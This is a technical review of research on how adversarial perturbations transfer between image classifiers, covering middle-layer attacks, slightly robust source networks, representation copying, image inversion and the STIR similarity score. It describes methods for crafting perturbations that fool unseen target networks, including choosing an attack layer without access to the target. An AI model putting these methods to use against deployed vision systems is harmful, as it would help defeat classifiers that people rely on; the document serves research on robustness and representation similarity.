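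In other experiments, VGG networks were better sources for attacks. *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* (Li, Guo and Chen, 2020) used a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, to attack four networks with other designs. With perturbations limited to 0.03, or about 8/255, the basic output attack caused errors on 43.1% of images. Strengthening its effect at a middle layer raised this to between 77% and 80%, depending on the method. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), which searches for perturbations in the internal space of an image generator, had an average success rate of 98.4% when the source was the closely related VGG16. The paper attributes this to VGG16's simpler, more generic features.

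That seems to contradict Inkawhich and colleagues, but generic features could explain both results. Disturbing these features may be enough to make other networks fail, but changing them toward "hippo" in VGG19 may not change them toward "hippo" in other networks. Even in the original experiments, VGG19's best attack raised ResNet50's error rate by 15 points more than the best alternative method did, but made it choose the target class only 2 points more often. So the result is evidence that VGG19 shares fewer class-specific sensitivities with the other networks, but not that its middle features are unrelated to theirs.

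### Does moving the features farther increase transfer?

Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, measured plain distance, but only in the source network. As in their 2018 work, they strengthened an existing adversarial example at one layer, here by pushing the activations farther in the direction they had already moved. They divided the new shift at each layer by the original shift and plotted this ratio against depth.

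The curve usually peaks at the layer under attack. Attacks on one of the last layers produce no peak, because the original output attack had already moved those layers about as far as it could. Huang and colleagues found that the latest layer with a peak was usually the best one to attack, or close to it. With ResNet18, SENet18 and DenseNet121 as sources and a basic output attack as the starting point, this rule picked the best layer for every target. With GoogLeNet as the source, it picked a slightly worse layer, which reduced SENet18's accuracy to 33.1%, compared with 31.8% for the best layer. An attacker can therefore choose a layer without access to the target.

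A large effect on the source network does not guarantee transfer, though. In 2018, Huang and colleagues found that moving the attack on ResNet18 from its third block to its fourth weakened transfer considerably, even though it lowered the source's accuracy under attack from 7.4% to 5.5%.

Li, Guo and Chen nevertheless say that larger middle-layer disturbance generally goes with higher transfer. With ResNet-50 as the source, their attack disturbed the middle layer more than Huang and colleagues' attack did, and its average success rate against ten ImageNet classifiers was higher, at 60.4% versus 56.5%.

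The direction in which an attack moves the features also matters. Li and colleagues (2023) compared two VGG-19 networks that were identical up to a middle layer and differed above it. In any fixed direction, moving the features farther did more damage to both networks. But for a given distance along the original attack direction, any added sideways movement made the attack less effective on the target. An attack designed to avoid sideways movement moved the features less than Huang and colleagues' method and still increased the target's prediction loss from 4.08 to 4.54. Distance in the source is therefore a useful guide to transfer when one attack is scaled up, but less useful when comparing attacks that move the features in different directions.

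### Middle layers as common ground

*Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2021) makes the strongest claim about shared middle layers. It argues that early layers detect colors and edges, middle layers detect textures common to many architectures, datasets and tasks, and late layers represent objects in task-specific ways. Nakka and Salzmann trained a separate network, called a generator, to produce perturbations. Its only training objective was to maximize the squared distance between clean and perturbed activations at one middle layer of the source network.

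Across 20 pairings of different ImageNet classifiers, the middle-layer generator had an average fooling rate (the share of images whose label changes) of 86.8%, compared with 73.5% and 76.5% for two generators trained against the source's output. Perturbations were limited to 10/255. The middle-layer generator's average rate was lowest with VGG-16 as the source, at 71.6%, and ranged from 83.0% to 94.9% with the other four sources.

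Training the generator on paintings instead made little difference to the rate (87.8%), but training it on chest X-rays lowered the rate to 62.0%. Output-based generators trained on X-rays reached only about 41%. These averages include tests on the source network itself.

In a more extreme test, the source network was trained to read chest X-rays, and the generator was also trained only on X-rays. The generator still fooled ImageNet classifiers 60.4% of the time, compared with 37.1% and 34.5% for the alternatives. This suggests that photographs and X-rays have features in common, though some of these may be inherited if Nakka and Salzmann's copy of the X-ray network started its training from ImageNet weights, as the original CheXNet did.

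Generators trained on classifiers also disrupted object detectors, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. The middle-layer generator reduced the detectors' mean average precision from 62.7 to 9.3. The output-based generators reduced it to about 14.5, so most of the damage did not depend on attacking a middle layer. All three methods had little effect on two adversarially trained classifiers, whose error rates rose by only 3.3 and 7.1 points under the middle-layer attack.

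Nakka and Salzmann also looked inside a target network, but only at its final representation. They mapped 1,000 clean images and their perturbed versions in two dimensions. The middle-layer perturbations clearly separated the two groups, but those from one of the output-based generators did not. Such maps distort distances, so this is weaker evidence than Inkawhich and colleagues' curves, but it supports the view that the target's errors come with large changes in its features.

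### Shared features or less overfitting?

Another explanation for much of this is that middle-layer attacks might transfer better simply because they overfit less to the source network. An attack on the output can exploit details of how the source turns its features into labels, which doesn't help against other networks. A middle-layer attack doesn't use the later layers, so it can't exploit those details.

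The two explanations overlap, since an attack that avoids what is specific to the source network must still affect something in the target. But they predict different results in several experiments.

Some results clearly support the overfitting explanation. Huang, Katsman and colleagues proposed that attacks on late layers fail because the source's decision boundary becomes too simple there. At the last layer it is exactly linear, while the boundary many networks would agree on is probably curved. They built two versions of ResNet18 with three extra layers at the end, and put nonlinear functions between those layers in only one version. Transfer deteriorated less in the later layers of the nonlinear version, so the shape of the source's final stage affects transfer.

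Li and colleagues tested the same idea with ten pairs of VGG-19 networks. While computing an output attack on the source, they replaced parts of the gradient that came from its upper layers with the corresponding parts from the target. Each replacement increased transfer considerably, as we would expect if disagreement between the upper layers were a major obstacle.

An attack can also transfer well without any hidden-layer objective. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) benchmarked many attacks, with ResNet-50 as the source and a perturbation limit of 16/255. The basic iterative attack on the output fooled VGG-16 36.5% of the time and Inception-v3 17.7% of the time. An output attack that averages gradients from several nearby points fooled them 84.7% and 64.3% of the time. High untargeted transfer is therefore poor evidence for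 shared middle-layer features, even when the attack was on a middle layer.

Targeted attacks work best at layers about three-quarters of the way through the network, just before the auxiliary classifiers begin to agree closely with the network's own output. Avoiding the final classifier therefore can't be all that matters, since the earliest layers are farthest from it. Inkawhich and colleagues interpret the peak as the point where a network has formed its concepts of the classes but has not yet adapted them to its own way of producing an answer.

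Adding the source's output loss raised the one-layer attack's success rate between two ImageNet classifiers from 19.4% to 40.3%, which suggests that this loss does not mainly encourage overfitting. But it did harm when the source had learned all 1,000 classes and the target only 15 broader categories. In that setting, with a ResNet50 as the source and a DenseNet121 as the target, adding the output loss lowered the five-layer attack's success rate from 45.5% to 36.3%. The output loss helped slightly when the source had learned the 15 categories and the target all 1,000 classes, and also when the two networks had learned different sets of 15 categories. An output attack can therefore exploit details of the source's task that are irrelevant to the target's, but adding the output loss is not always harmful when the labels differ.

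The disruption curves provide the best evidence for shared features. Less overfitting could explain why a perturbation causes more errors, but not why the target's middle layers begin to resemble the particular class the attacker chose in the source's middle layers. The networks must share some sensitivities related to that class.

Networks can share these sensitivities without having trained on the same images. Inkawhich and colleagues created two training sets, A and B, with ten categories in common but no images in common. The "bird" category, for example, contained jays and magpies in A, and robins and chickadees in B. The five-layer attack from a ResNet50 trained on A made a DenseNet121 trained on B give the chosen class 61.9% of the time, compared with 75.4% when both networks had trained on B. Training on different sets reduced the output attack's success rate proportionally more,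 from 21.4% to 11.7%.

An important limitation of the auxiliary classifiers is that they detect whether a layer contains information about a class, regardless of how the network encodes it. Two networks could represent birds using different features and still both show high disruption if the perturbation added something bird-like to the image. One could partly test this by comparing the disruption that a middle-layer attack causes across the target's layers with that of an output attack that transfers equally often. If the curves were the same, the networks would share the sensitivities, and attacking a middle layer would be just one way of finding them.

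### Evidence from newer networks

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report comparable layer-by-layer curves. Recent studies of vision foundation models, which are large networks that developers adapt to many tasks, focus on whether an attack harms performance on those tasks. For instance, *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) proposes an attack on the attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that combines information from different regions of an image.

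Pulfer and colleagues found little transfer between separately trained foundation models, but their attack differed from those in the older studies in two ways. It disrupted the features at the end of the network, which may be more specific to that network than mid-layer features are. It also used much smaller perturbations, aiming for a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels, or a typical change of about 2.6 on the 0-to-255 scale, while Inkawhich and colleagues allowed every value to change by up to 16. Either difference could account for the lower transfer, so the older findings remain untested on these models.

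Another study, *Defense That Attacks* (2025), suggests that the source network's features affect transfer, as well as its final classifier. It found that perturbations computed on adversarially trained networks transfer better across architectures than those computed on standard ones. Maps of the pixels that most influenced each network's answer showed that standard networks relied on small areas of the image. The paper concludes that adversarial training makes a network use broader visual features that many other networks also use. Like most newer work, however, it infers this from the source network and the target's errors, without measuring the target's hidden layers.

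## Perturbations that copy another image's representation

An attack can also copy the representation of a particular image. The attacker picks a guide image, such as a photo of a hippo, and perturbs a picture of something else until the source network represents the two almost identically. If the target network also represents them similarly, the networks share more than a sensitivity to the same changes. This similarity mostly fails to transfer when the source is an ordinary network, but transfers much better when the source has had a little adversarial training. Researchers disagree about why.

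### Why copying is a stricter test

Write x₀ for the starting image, g for the guide and f_B for the target network's layer. Disruption transfers if f_B(x₀ + δ) is far from f_B(x₀), and in a layer with 2,048 units there are a great many directions in which it could go. Copying transfers only if

f_B(x₀ + δ) ≈ f_B(g),

which fixes both the direction and the length of the shift. A large perturbation may damage a picture so badly that every network's features move, but it is very unlikely to move them all to the same hippo. The test is also stricter than the class probabilities that Inkawhich and colleagues measured, because many different representations can look like a hippo to an auxiliary classifier.

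Copying the guide's representation doesn't require the two networks to encode the guide in the same way, since each has its own vector for it. If the perturbation added a hippo to the picture, any competent network's representation of the picture would move toward its representation of the guide. The limit on pixel changes is meant to prevent this.

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, minimized ‖f_l(x) − f_l(g)‖², where g is the guide image, over images x within 10/255 of the starting image. They tried 100 random pairs of images on Caffenet, an early ImageNet classifier. The attack used no labels, but Caffenet gave 95% of the perturbed images the guide's label. In 71% of cases, the perturbed image and the guide had exactly the same three nearest neighbors in the attacked layer. The attack in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016)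 is similar, and can stop once the distance between representations falls below a threshold.

The copying mostly did not transfer between networks. Across several networks, an average of 54% of the images made with one network fooled the others, but the others usually did not give them the guide's label.

### Copying from networks of graded robustness

*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) measured the target's representation directly and varied the source's robustness. The sources were ten ResNet50 classifiers trained on ImageNet, one in the standard way and nine adversarially. The robustness parameter, which is the maximum Euclidean length of the perturbations used in training, ranged from 0 (standard) to 5.

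Most of these perturbation lengths are tiny. An ImageNet picture at the usual size has 150,528 color values, so a perturbation of length 1, spread evenly, changes each value by about 0.7 on the 0-to-255 scale. A length of 0.1 changes each value by less than 0.07. A "slightly robust" network therefore resists changes that are far too small to see.

Springer and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet images, each from a different class, and randomly chose 10 as guides. They perturbed each of the other 990 toward each guide, with a limit of 16/255, which gave 9,900 perturbed images per source. The attack minimized the distance between the perturbed image's representation and the guide's in the source's penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. At each step it also randomly resized, cropped and flipped the image, a common way of improving transfer.

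They then fed the perturbed images and the guides to twelve target networks. For each pair, they computed the cosine similarity between the two representations in the target's penultimate layer. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

In a separate experiment, they attacked the source's output. They assigned each of the 1,000 pictures a random wrong class and counted how often the target network chose that class. The table gives both results for six of the targets. ViT is a transformer trained to classify images, and CLIP is a network trained to match images with captions. The numbers in the column headings are the source's robustness parameters.

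| Target | Cosine, 0 | Cosine, 0.1 | Cosine, 1 | Cosine, 5 | Chosen class, 0 | Chosen class, 0.1 | Chosen class, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.486 | 0.333 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.284 | 0.497 | 0.484 | 0.321 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| DenseNet121 | 0.672 | 0.726 | 0.679 | 0.584 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| EfficientNetB4 | 0.085 | 0.237 | 0.202 | 0.074 | 39.6% | 68.9% | 53.6% |
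| ViT | 0.066 | 0.195 | 0.203 | 0.086 | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.585 | 0.613 | 0.566 | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

For all twelve targets, the cosine similarity rises with the source's robustness and then falls. It peaks at a robustness parameter of 0.1 or 0.5 for the eight convolutional targets and between 0.25 and 1 for the four transformers. Class transfer peaks at similar values, and the gain from using a robust source doesn't depend on the loss function. With the ordinary cross-entropy loss, the success rate against VGG16 rose from 9.6% with a standard source to 59.4% with a source whose parameter was 0.1.

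The pattern was weaker on CIFAR-10. Springer and colleagues report in their appendix that the similarity in VGG16 rose only from 0.736 to 0.749 before falling to 0.638 at a parameter of 1. Most targets peaked at 0.03 or 0.05, which is about the same place as on ImageNet after adjusting for image size. A CIFAR-10 picture has one forty-ninth as many color values, so a length of 0.04 there means the same change per value as 0.28 on ImageNet.

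### The claim of universal features

Springer and colleagues define the features of two networks as overlapping when the input patterns that affect one network's features also affect the other's. This is the shared sensitivity described in earlier sections.

Standard networks share few features, but class errors can still transfer between them because changing a few especially vulnerable features may be enough to change the label. For example, attacks from the standard source made EfficientNetB4 predict the attacker's class 39.6% of the time, but the copying attack left its representations almost perpendicular to those of the guide images.

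On this view, the features of slightly robust networks overlap substantially with those of every network tested. Very robust networks don't use many of the fragile features that standard networks rely on, so an attack computed on a very robust network doesn't change those features.

In *Uncovering Universal Features* (2021), a workshop version of the work, Springer and colleagues make the larger argument that a slightly robust network usually shares features with every other network trained on the same data. If so, studying one slightly robust network could teach us something about every standard one, which would be very useful for interpretability research. This is an odd form of universality, because it holds between slightly robust networks and standard ones but not among the standard ones.

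The idea came from an earlier preprint by the same three researchers, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021). They rebuilt the CIFAR-10 test set by starting from random pictures and changing each one, with no stated limit, until its representation in a chosen ResNet50 resembled that of a given test image. They then used a separately trained standard ResNet50 to classify the results. Its accuracy was 58.3% when the pictures were made using another standard network, 79.9% when they were made using one with a robustness parameter of 1/16, and 56.3% at a parameter of 1.

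Springer and colleagues treat 58.3% as low, and it is low compared with 79.9%, but it is well above the 10% that guessing would give. Two standard networks of the same design must have had a good deal in common for one to recognize so many of the other's copies, so "few shared features" seems too strong, at least for this pair.

### How similar are unrelated images?

The significance of a cosine similarity of 0.5 depends on how similar two unrelated images already are in that network. For example, CLIP's similarity with a standard source, 0.529, is higher than VGG16's with any source, yet class attacks from the same standard source almost never worked on CLIP. Springer and colleagues report how often unperturbed images already receive the chosen class, but they give no such baseline for cosine similarity.

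Other studies give rough averages for the cosine similarity between different images' representations. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, a different team from the one behind the transfer theorems) compared all pairs among 5,000 everyday photographs and found averages of 0.47 in CLIP's image network and 0.56 in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. Many layers end by setting negative activations to zero, which makes negative cosines impossible and can partly explain high averages, but the networks in this comparison had high averages without that step. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) gives a lower average for CLIP, about 0.3.

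CLIP's 0.529 is therefore somewhere between 0.06 and 0.23 above the level for unrelated images. Neither baseline is directly comparable with that score, because the photographs were different and the layers may have been too.

This objection does not undermine the rise and fall, because a target's baseline is the same whichever source the attacker uses. Scores can therefore be compared fairly along a row of the table, but not between rows. For example, DenseNet121's score of 0.672 does not show that it shares more with the standard ResNet50 than VGG16 does, at 0.333.

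The lowest value in each row also gives a rough upper limit for the baseline, if we assume that trying to copy a guide doesn't make an image less like it. For ViT that limit is 0.066, so the peak of 0.206 is a real gain, but the copy and the guide are still about 78 degrees apart, which makes "substantial overlap" a generous description. For VGG16 the limit is 0.333, which is also the result with a standard source. That source may have transferred nothing, or it may have transferred quite a lot if the true baseline is, for example, 0.1. On CIFAR-10, CLIP's similarity stayed between 0.755 and 0.773 whatever the source, which suggests that the baseline accounts for nearly all of it.

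A better measure, which would have required no new attacks, compares each perturbed image's similarity to its own guide with its average similarity to the other nine guides. Springer and colleagues' two-dimensional maps of the target representations allow an informal version of this comparison. With slightly robust sources, the perturbed images cluster tightly by guide, even in CLIP, but with the standard source they mostly don't. This supports a real difference between the sources, though the maps don't show its size.

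### What a failed copy can prove

Even with a perfect baseline, if a perturbation made on a standard network failed to copy the guide's representation in other networks, that would be weak evidence that the standard network's features are unusual. Many different perturbations can match the guide's representation in the source network, because the attack can adjust 150,528 color values and has to match only 2,048 activations. The attack tends to find the easiest of these perturbations, which may rely on sensitivities that only the source has.

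Suppose the source computes s + 10p and the target computes s + 10q, where s, p and q are separate coordinates of the input. To raise the source's activation by 1, plain gradient descent from zero changes s by 1/101 and p by 10/101, so the target's activation rises by only about 0.01. If adversarial training removed the source's sensitivity to p, the attack would have to change s by 1, and the target's activation would also rise by 1. The attack on the standard source transfers poorly because it barely changes s, even though both networks use s.

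The similarity also depends on the layer. In Inkawhich and colleagues' experiments with standard networks, the target's resemblance to the chosen class was strong in the middle layers and dropped sharply in the last few. Springer and colleagues both attacked and measured the penultimate layer, where the features are most specific to how each network produces labels. The networks they compared could still agree much more in earlier layers, despite the low similarities they found.

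Their contrast between features and labels is also indirect, because the copying attack and the class attack produced different perturbations. Showing that class errors transfer without many features changing would require measuring the target's features under the class attack itself. Features with a low similarity to the guide may also have changed a lot, but in some other direction.

### Why transfer falls again

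Springer and colleagues speculate that very robust networks drop fragile features. This is plausible, but they don't report how closely the perturbed images matched the guides in the source network. A very robust source network's representations are harder to change, by design. At a parameter of 5, the attack can still make much larger changes than that, because changing every value by 16/255 gives a Euclidean length of about 24, but the perturbed image may well not match the guide closely in the source. If it doesn't, it won't match closely in the target either, even if the two networks use exactly the same features. Reporting the similarity reached in the source alongside each figure would settle this.

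*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) explains the peak in class transfer by two other quantities, smoothness and gradient similarity. Smoothness is how little the gradient of the source's loss changes as the input changes. An attack builds a perturbation in many small steps, and on a smooth network the early steps remain useful. Gradient similarity is the cosine between the source's and the target's loss gradients at the same image.

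Across networks with increasing amounts of adversarial training, smoothness improved quickly at first and then leveled off, while gradient similarity fell gradually throughout. Slight robustness would then help because the gain in smoothness outweighs the small loss of similarity, and further robustness would hurt because similarity keeps falling after smoothness has leveled off.

This fits poorly with the claim of universal features. If slightly robust networks shared more sensitivities with standard ones, their gradients should become more alike, at least at first. The small example above predicts the same thing, so it cannot be the whole explanation either. But Zhang and colleagues measured gradients of the output loss at unperturbed images. They did not try to copy hidden representations, and a perturbation of 16/255 moves far from the unperturbed image.

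They also made good source networks without adversarial training. The figures below are for a ResNet18 attacking a VGG16 on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Training of the source | Chosen class |
|---|---|
| Standard | 32.7% |
| Adversarial | 52.4% |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 65.7% |
| Penalty on the input Jacobian | 69.6% |
| Both of the last two | 77.6% |

Sharpness-aware minimization looks for weights that can change slightly without doing much harm, and the Jacobian penalty directly limits how strongly the output reacts to changes in the input. Neither method trains on perturbed images, so slight adversarial training is not unique, at least for transferring a class.

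### Robust sources in a larger set of networks

All the sources in the copying experiment were ResNet50s, because Springer and colleagues used robust networks that others had already trained. The experiment used only one network at each level of robustness and averaged its results over only ten guides. A general claim about slightly robust networks needs tests on other network designs.

*Defense That Attacks* (December 2025) covers 36 adversarially trained architectures, both convolutional networks and transformers. Its transfer tests used four small architectures as sources and eight larger ones as targets, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 images after an untargeted attack at 16/255. Without an attack, the standard targets averaged about 78% and the adversarially trained ones about 64%.

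| Source | Standard targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Adversarially trained sources lowered the accuracy of standard targets more than standard sources did in 27 of the 32 pairings. Most of the five exceptions involved closely related networks, such as a small EfficientNet attacking a large one, where the target's accuracy was 14.4% with the standard source and 22.9% with the adversarially trained one. This fits the idea that standard networks have sensitivities specific to their design, which help an attack only when the target has a similar design.

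This confirms that the advantage of adversarially trained sources is not limited to ResNet50. It doesn't confirm the peak, because the study used only one level of adversarial training, with a limit of 2/255. That level is not especially slight, since a change of 2/255 to every value has a Euclidean length of about 3, which is near the top of Springer and colleagues' range. The study also doesn't test copying, because it recorded only wrong answers. Its largest effect was between two adversarially trained networks, which raises the possibility that robust networks resemble one another more than they resemble standard ones.

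## Images that one network cannot tell apart, shown to another

The copying attack in the previous section changed an image's representation while keeping the image nearly the same. The reverse experiment allows any change to the image that keeps the source network's representation fixed, then checks whether the target's representation also stays fixed. If it does, the two networks share an invariance, meaning that the same change leaves both representations unaffected. By this test, two standard networks that differ only in their random starting weights share much less than their linear CKA of 0.967 suggests. Adversarially trained networks share much more on average, though researchers could still find images that separated the two networks in every pair they tried.

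### How to invert a representation

Inversion starts with a guide image g and a layer l of the source network, and looks for a different image x that produces almost the same activations there. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the guide image through the source network and record f_l(g).
2. Pick a starting image, which can be random pixels or an unrelated photograph.
3. Run the current image x through the network as far as layer l, and compute the relative distance ‖f_l(x) − f_l(g)‖ / ‖f_l(g)‖.
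4. Compute how this distance depends on each pixel value, and change the pixels slightly in the direction that reduces it. The network's weights stay the same.
5. Repeat the last two steps until the distance is close to zero.

The result is an inverted image. The later layers receive almost the same activations from both images, so the network gives both the same answer. The earlier layers may respond to the two images quite differently.

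As with the copying attack, many images satisfy the condition. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values and the last hidden layer of a ResNet18 has 512 units, so any image can be changed slightly in at least 2,560 independent directions with almost no effect on that layer's activations. The starting image largely determines which of the matching images the search finds.

The quality of the match also matters. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) accepted an inverted image only if it met two conditions. The source network had to put it in the same class as the guide image, and its activations had to be much closer to the guide's, by three different measures, than those of randomly paired natural images are to each other. They call these images "model metamers", after the vision-science term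 for physically different stimuli that people cannot distinguish.

### A score for shared invariance

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, proposed a score called STIR, for Similarity Through Inverted Representations. One takes a set of guide images X, inverts each of them on the source network A to get a second set X′, and feeds both sets to the target network B. The score is

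STIR(B | A) = average of CKA(f_B(X), f_B(X′)),

with the average taken over repeated samples of images. Unlike ordinary CKA, STIR compares one network's representations of two sets of images, and the source network matters only because it determines what X′ looks like.

Nanda and colleagues argue that ordinary similarity scores cannot measure shared invariance. They define an invariance as an intervention on the input that leaves the output unchanged. Ordinary scores use only observations, in the form of recorded activations, and a central result in the study of causality is that observations alone cannot determine the effect of an intervention. Finding out what a network ignores therefore requires changing its input and checking whether the output changes.

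They also point out that shared invariance has a direction. A network that gives the same output for every input shares all the invariances of any other network, but other networks don't share all of its invariances. CKA has the same value in both directions, so it cannot express this. (Linear CKA is undefined when a representation never varies, so STIR could not score this particular example either.)

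The two scores differ widely for the small networks from the section on CKA. A computes (x₁, 10x₃) and C computes (x₁, 10x₄), and their CKA on the four data points is 1. Inverting on A restores x₁ and x₃ but leaves x₂ and x₄ at their starting values, because A doesn't depend on them. If x₄ starts at 1 or −1 at random, C's second unit is 10 or −10 instead of 0, and STIR(C | A) is about 0.01.

High STIR scores can mislead in two ways. First, linear CKA stays the same if all of B's representations shift or rotate together, so they could move a long way between X and X′ without lowering the score. Second, the source network may have few invariances. If its layer passed on the image unchanged, every inverted image would be a copy of its guide, and STIR would be 1 for any target. Feather and colleagues note that such a network would also pass their own test.

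### Networks that differ only in their random seed

Nanda and colleagues trained ResNet18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights, some normally and some adversarially, with perturbations of Euclidean length up to 1. They inverted 1,000 training images, starting from random pixels, and took measurements at the layer just before the output. The last column of the table gives the share of inverted images that the source and target networks put in the same class.

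| Source | Target | CKA | STIR | Same class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, seed 1 | Standard, seed 2 | 0.967 | 0.562 | 34.7% |
| Standard, seed 2 | Standard, seed 1 | 0.967 | 0.605 | 52.1% |
| Robust, seed 1 | Robust, seed 2 | 0.937 | 0.939 | 90.1% |
| Robust, seed 2 | Robust, seed 1 | 0.937 | 0.934 | 89.1% |
| Standard | Robust | 0.536 | 0.405 | 14.0% |
| Robust | Standard | 0.536 | 0.509 | 55.5% |

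By CKA, the two standard networks are slightly more similar to each other than the two robust ones are, but by STIR they are far less similar. Class agreement supports STIR, because two standard networks of the same design, trained on the same pictures, chose the same class for only about a third to a half of the images that one of them represents almost exactly like ordinary training pictures.

Intermediate STIR scores are harder to interpret. When the source network was standard and the target robust, the two agreed on 14.0% of the images, only slightly more than the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, yet STIR was 0.405. A score of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean that the networks share 60% of their invariances.

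The choice of source network affects STIR most when the two networks differ in robustness. Nanda and colleagues also trained a weaker robust network, using one step instead of ten to compute each training perturbation. Under attack, its accuracy was 34.6%, compared with 51.5% for the fully trained robust network and 0% for the standard one. In every pairing, STIR was higher when the more robust network was the source. It was 0.52 from the weaker robust network to the standard one and 0.34 in the other direction. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to adversarial training, which they say removes "bad" invariances, so a robust network mostly ignores things that a standard network ignores too.

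For standard networks, STIR falls from the early layers to the late ones. We would expect some of this decline whatever the networks had learned. Feather and colleagues observe that early layers usually have few invariances, so their inverted images closely resemble the guides, and that in a network without feedback, later layers cannot recover information that an earlier layer has discarded. High scores in early layers are therefore weak evidence of shared features. The robust networks are more interesting because their scores stayed almost as high in the late layers, where two networks could differ much more in what they discard.

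Nanda and colleagues found the same contrast when one ResNet18 was trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on CIFAR-100. Adversarial training raised the scores at every layer, even though the two networks had learned different categories. They also compared ResNet18, ResNet34, VGG16 and VGG19. The two ResNets scored high with each other under either kind of training, but the other combinations reached similar scores only with adversarial training.

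In another experiment, the researchers trained a ResNet18 on 5,000 images, then on 10,000, and so on up to 45,000. STIR between each version and the one before it rose as the training set grew, then leveled off.

### Images chosen to separate two networks

All these scores depend on which inverted images the search happens to find. Researchers can instead look for the images on which two networks differ most.

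Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, introduced this idea to compare models of human vision. A controversial stimulus is an image to which two networks respond in clearly different ways. For two digit classifiers A and B and two digits a and b, they started from random noise and searched for the image x that maximizes

min{ p_A(a | x), 1 − p_A(b | x), p_B(b | x), 1 − p_B(a | x) },

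where p_A(a | x) is the probability that A assigns to digit a being in the image. The score is high only if A detects a and not b, while B detects b and not a.

Unlike an adversarial example, a controversial stimulus doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, because two networks that give incompatible answers cannot both be right. The search for such a stimulus can fail, for example if both networks associate exactly the same regions of image space with the two digits.

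Golan and colleagues tested all 36 pairs of nine digit classifiers and showed 720 of the resulting images to 30 people. When both classifiers had learned only to map images to labels, the images usually looked meaningless to people, even though one network might be confident of a 7 and the other of a 3. Training on pictures of things other than digits did not prevent this. The classifier that best predicted people's judgments used a separate generative model for each digit, which learned what images of that digit look like.

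Nanda and colleagues adapted the method to hidden layers. They searched for images x′ that minimize

‖f_A(x′) − f_A(x)‖ − ‖f_B(x′) − f_B(x)‖,

so that A's representation stays near the guide's while B's moves as far from it as possible. With these images, STIR fell to between 0.054 and 0.096 for every combination in the table above. The two robust networks, at 0.078 and 0.096, did hardly better than the two standard ones, at 0.064 and 0.085.

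This result rules out any claim that two of these networks are insensitive to exactly the same image changes. It is weak evidence about how much they have in common, because almost any difference between two networks would be enough to produce it. Suppose B's most sensitive direction lies almost entirely within the directions to which A is sensitive, with a cosine of 0.99. The direction of the small part that lies outside still has a cosine of √(1 − 0.99²), or about 0.14, with B's most sensitive direction. A step along it doesn't change A's layer, but changes B's layer by at least 14% as much as an equally long step along B's most sensitive direction. The search can change the image by any amount, so it can make up for the smaller effect by taking a step about seven times as long.

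Nanda and colleagues call the worst case too pessimistic to be useful for comparing networks, and use the ordinary score in the rest of their paper. That choice is reasonable for studying whether training tends to produce similar features. It is less reassuring for one use they suggest, checking for regulators that an updated network has kept the old version's invariances, because a high average gives no protection against an attacker who can choose the image.

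As a less extreme measure, Nanda and colleagues recorded how far an image had to move to become controversial. The average Euclidean distance was 8.6 in both directions for the standard pair, and 17.1 and 16.2 for the robust pair. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 8.6 means a typical change of about 40 on the 0-to-255 scale, so these images differ greatly from the original. They take the larger distances for the robust pair to confirm that it shares more invariances.

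The mixed pair suggests another explanation, that the distance mainly measures how hard it is to change a network's representation at all. The distance was 19.3 in the direction with the lower STIR score and 7.4 in the direction with the higher one, the reverse of the expected order. Across all six cases, it was between 16 and 20 when the network whose representation had to change was robust, and between 7 and 9 when that network was standard.

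### Which matching images does the search find?

Inverted images may not be typical of what a network ignores. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their search may not sample evenly from all the images that match a guide. It could favor images that vary in ways peculiar to the source network, and do so more for some networks than for others, though they know of no reason to expect this.

Their larger-scale results on standard networks agree with those of Nanda and colleagues. They inverted images at successive layers of many vision networks, starting from noise, and had all the other networks classify the resulting images. The other networks generally failed to classify images from the late layers of a standard ResNet50 and of three networks trained without labels. Other networks classified images from adversarially trained networks significantly better.

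People also had trouble recognizing the inverted images. Across 219 layers of different networks, the images that people could recognize were largely the ones that other networks classified correctly. Feather and colleagues conclude that each standard network has its own invariances in addition to those the task requires.

The paper also uses this result to infer what adversarial training does. If the training only added new invariances peculiar to each network, the inverted images could vary in even more ways, and other networks should classify them less accurately. Other networks classified them more accurately, so the training must remove some invariances peculiar to each network. This fits the direction of the STIR scores.

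Results for standard networks depend on the sampling method. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) compared gradient-based inversion with a gradient-free search on a standard and a robust ResNet50. For late layers of the standard network, other networks correctly classified images from the gradient-free search far more often than images from inversion. The images from the search were also farther from the original photographs, so closeness to the originals does not explain the difference. A standard network evidently ignores some changes that other networks also ignore, but gradient descent from noise tends to miss them.

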